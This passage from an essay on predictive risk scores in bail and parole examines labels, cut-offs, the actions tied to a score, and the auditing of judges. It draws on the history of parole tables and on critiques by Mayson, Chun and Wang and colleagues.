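| Fitting method | Points for facts that went with new arrests | How to turn past cases into weights |
| Outcome label and training data | New arrests among people whom courts had released | That any arrest counts, and that old cases are a fair guide |
| Cut-offs | Seven points become a 5, and "young" means under 23 | Where to divide one group from the next |
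| Action | Supervision, cash bail or detention | What to do about the risk, and who suffers if the prediction is wrong |

**The fitting method is the easiest part to keep**, and it also seems to matter least. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that a simple model using two facts about each defendant predicted nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. A county could replace one reasonable formula with another and see little change in accuracy.

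The label and the data are harder to keep because they reflect earlier decisions. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to need readmission because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to withhold that care would have put them in danger.

Wang and colleagues also report that in some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to develop it. In the earlier example of a violence flag, 15 per cent of the people flagged were rearrested for violence. If violent rearrest were a tenth as common and the tool otherwise worked equally well, the figure would be under 2 per cent.

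The cut-off depends on how much harm someone is willing to do to prevent another harm, although it looks technical. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the standard argument from decision theory that once someone sets a penalty for each kind of mistake, the best decision for each group follows from its recorded rate. For detention, let q be the chance of a new arrest, A the harm of an arrest that jail would have prevented, and D the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

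1. Releasing the person has an expected harm of q × A.
2. Detaining the person has an expected harm of (1 − q) × D.
3. The two are equal when q = D ÷ (D + A), so that is the cut-off.

| Harm of a needless detention, compared with a preventable arrest | Detain if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |

The shoplifter, at about 40 per cent, goes to jail only under the first of these policies. In New Mexico even the highest category had a rate of about 40 per cent, so a county there that considered the two harms equal would have no reason to detain anyone on the score alone. A validation study cannot determine which of these policies to adopt. The calculation also ignores the harm that jail does to people who would have been arrested anyway, and counting that harm would raise the cut-offs further.

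A county can most freely change the action attached to a score, since it writes its own release conditions. It could keep the formula, rebuild the score on a better label, and respond to a high score by offering the defendant a ride to court instead of jailing them.

*Racializing Algorithms* argues that this kind of repair, like simply abolishing the tools, can leave deeper assumptions about race untouched, such as the idea that race is a fixed fact about people that the law merely finds. The history gives that objection some support. Davies and Hughes corrected Pearson and Moul's comparison and reversed their result, yet Hughes still treated a difference between Jews and non-Jews as obvious. But the correction was still worth making because it removed a piece of evidence against admitting families.

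### Whether correlation carries its past with it

The media theorist Wendy Chun would judge the fitting method more harshly. In her 2021 book *Discriminating Data*, as quoted in Beer's *Book Review*, she writes that correlation contains "the seeds of manipulation, segregation and misrepresentation". She argues that correlations which group people by likeness amplify old inequalities and help produce the behaviour they are supposed to predict. In her view, correlation and eugenic ideas of nature are both attempts to close off the future.

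The claim that the correlation coefficient itself brings eugenic conclusions with it doesn't fit the history well, because the same mathematics was useful against those conclusions. Yule used it to show that Pearson's estimates of inheritance were unreliable, and Goring used it to show that Lombroso's criminal type didn't exist.

Chun's argument is stronger when it concerns what institutions do with correlations. The PSA, for example, adds points for an earlier jail sentence, so one court's decision can raise a person's score in a later case. Hornell Hart's parole score also relied on likeness, since it estimated Will Smith's chances from other men with about 21 points. The danger comes from letting a person's likeness to others decide how the state treats them. A county that used the same correlations to find out which bus routes made people late for court would carry little of that danger.

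### Prediction and help

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, which she compares to a mirror held up to the past. If police arrested Black people more often than white people in the old data, any accurate forecast of arrests will repeat the difference. She therefore thinks that removing inputs linked to race, or adjusting the results to make them equal, only distorts the reflection. Unaided judges, in her view, would also reflect the past, but less clearly.

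The history supports her about unaided judgement. Before Illinois had a parole scale, its officials spent two or three minutes on each prisoner and sold some of the paroles. The history fits her comparison to a mirror less well, because later outcomes often differed from past ones. A year or two after the 1938 Illinois table was made, it was predicting too many violations. A county has to check whether a score is unfair because it reproduces past patterns, and also whether it is inaccurate because conditions have changed.

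Mayson also argues that the state has no basis for predicting serious crime if no data fairly represent it, and that "any arrest" is not an acceptable substitute. That rule would have barred Goring's work, which measured criminality by convictions and time in prison.

If the data are good enough, she wants officials to respond to risk with support whenever they can. This makes a mistaken label less harmful. In the invented group of 1,000 defendants, 120 of the 200 people labelled high risk were never rearrested. Jailing everyone with that label would lock up those 120 people needlessly, while offering help with transport or housing would give them an offer they may not have needed.

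Using a score to offer support doesn't correct a bad label, however. In the earlier example of unequal policing, two groups offended at the same rate but had arrest rates of 12 and 8 per cent. A county that offered help to everyone with a score above 10 per cent would give it all to the first group, even though the second has just as many people who will offend.

Help can also turn into control, as it did with the indeterminate sentence. A county that offers services based on a score should let defendants refuse them without receiving a higher score or a stricter release condition.

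### Whether optimising a prediction can be legitimate

Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further than Mayson. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and decide how to treat the person on that basis. They collected 47 examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS. They found some evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, among them poor labels, data from the wrong population, and good predictions that lead to bad decisions. They conclude that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can justify it.

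They illustrate this with an invented state, West Dakota, which replaces its minimum driving age with a statistical test of each applicant's accident risk. Families can no longer plan, because nobody knows when a teenager will qualify. Some move to richer neighbourhoods to improve the result. A rejected applicant can appeal but has no explanation to challenge.

A minimum driving age is a crude generalisation too, and it keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road. But it treats everyone of the same age alike, and a legislator had to defend it in public. Wang and colleagues think much of the appeal of predictive optimisation is that it seems to remove politics from policy. Pearson also presented his policy advice as free of politics when he said that his laboratory had no axes to grind and then recommended whom Britain should keep out.

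Wang and colleagues' default is close to the reasoning in *Ewert*, which also made officials responsible for checking their tools. The default is sound for detention but too strong as a general verdict, because some of the flaws also affect the alternatives. For example, a judge who predicts crime from memory has no better measure of crime than COMPAS does. The definition also fits a simple points scale only loosely, though Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply more strongly the more closely a tool fits the definition.

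Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose a milder approach, a series of questions that would make developers record why prediction suits the task and whether the data suit it too. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) instead treats advice as legitimate if it convinces the people it is for and the adviser has actively looked for as many counterarguments as possible. Pearson and Moul would have met the first condition, since they convinced some reviewers, but not the second, because critics had pointed out the weakness of a single-school sample three years before they published.

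### Auditing the score and auditing the judge

Defenders of risk scores answer that a written formula can at least be tested, while nobody can inspect a judge's intuition. They can also cite formulas' long record of doing well. According to Recht, a review in 2000 covered 136 comparisons between formulas and experts. The formula was clearly better in 46 per cent, the two were about equal in 48 per cent, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent.

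The psychologist Paul Meehl began collecting such comparisons in the 1940s, and the earliest he found was Burgess's. Two prison psychiatrists had sorted Illinois prisoners into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Of the men one psychiatrist called likely violators, 30 per cent violated parole, compared with 51 per cent for the other psychiatrist. Of the men below a cut-off of ten points on Burgess's scale, 51 per cent violated parole, and the scale made a prediction for every man. But that figure comes from the men he had used to build the scale, and nearly half of those below the cut-off kept their parole.

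Recht thinks the design of the contest between experts and formulas favours formulas. It allows only a few possible outcomes, gives both sides the same recorded facts and judges them on their average success, which is what a formula maximises. A defendant, however, cares about a single case. Meehl himself gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. An expert who notices the broken leg will predict better than the formula that night, but she will still lose the contest if she too often makes exceptions that turn out to be wrong.

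The history supports the defenders about testing, but **testing depends on having a record, and a formula is only one way to produce one.** Researchers could show that Illinois's tables had gone out of date because the tables were on paper. They could also check the hunches that Laune collected from prisoners, because he had written those down too. A judge could write "I think there is a one in three chance that he will miss court", and after a few hundred cases somebody could see how often she was right about the people she released. A secret formula such as COMPAS is harder to examine than written estimates like hers.

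A county can also keep a model and use it to check whether judges treat groups alike. Suppose a judge sees 400 defendants with the same low score, 200 from each of two groups, and detains 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. If she treated the groups alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. The check compares her decisions, so nobody has to guess what the detained people would have done if released. Mayson supports a related use of prediction, to diagnose inequality that existed before the algorithm.

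The gap is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove prejudice, because the judge may have known things the score leaves out. But if police catch members of the first group more easily, the judge treats them more harshly than the figures suggest.

The audit has to count both mistaken releases and mistaken detentions. If the county publishes only the crimes committed by people each judge released, judges can improve their record by releasing fewer people. The county should also publish each judge's detention rate for low-risk defendants.

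An audit like this would have been useful in Illinois before 1926. If officials had been paroling men with four points and refusing men with 14, an auditor with Burgess's table would have had good reason to ask why. The auditor could have used the table to decide which files to open first, though not to prove that anyone had paid for a parole.
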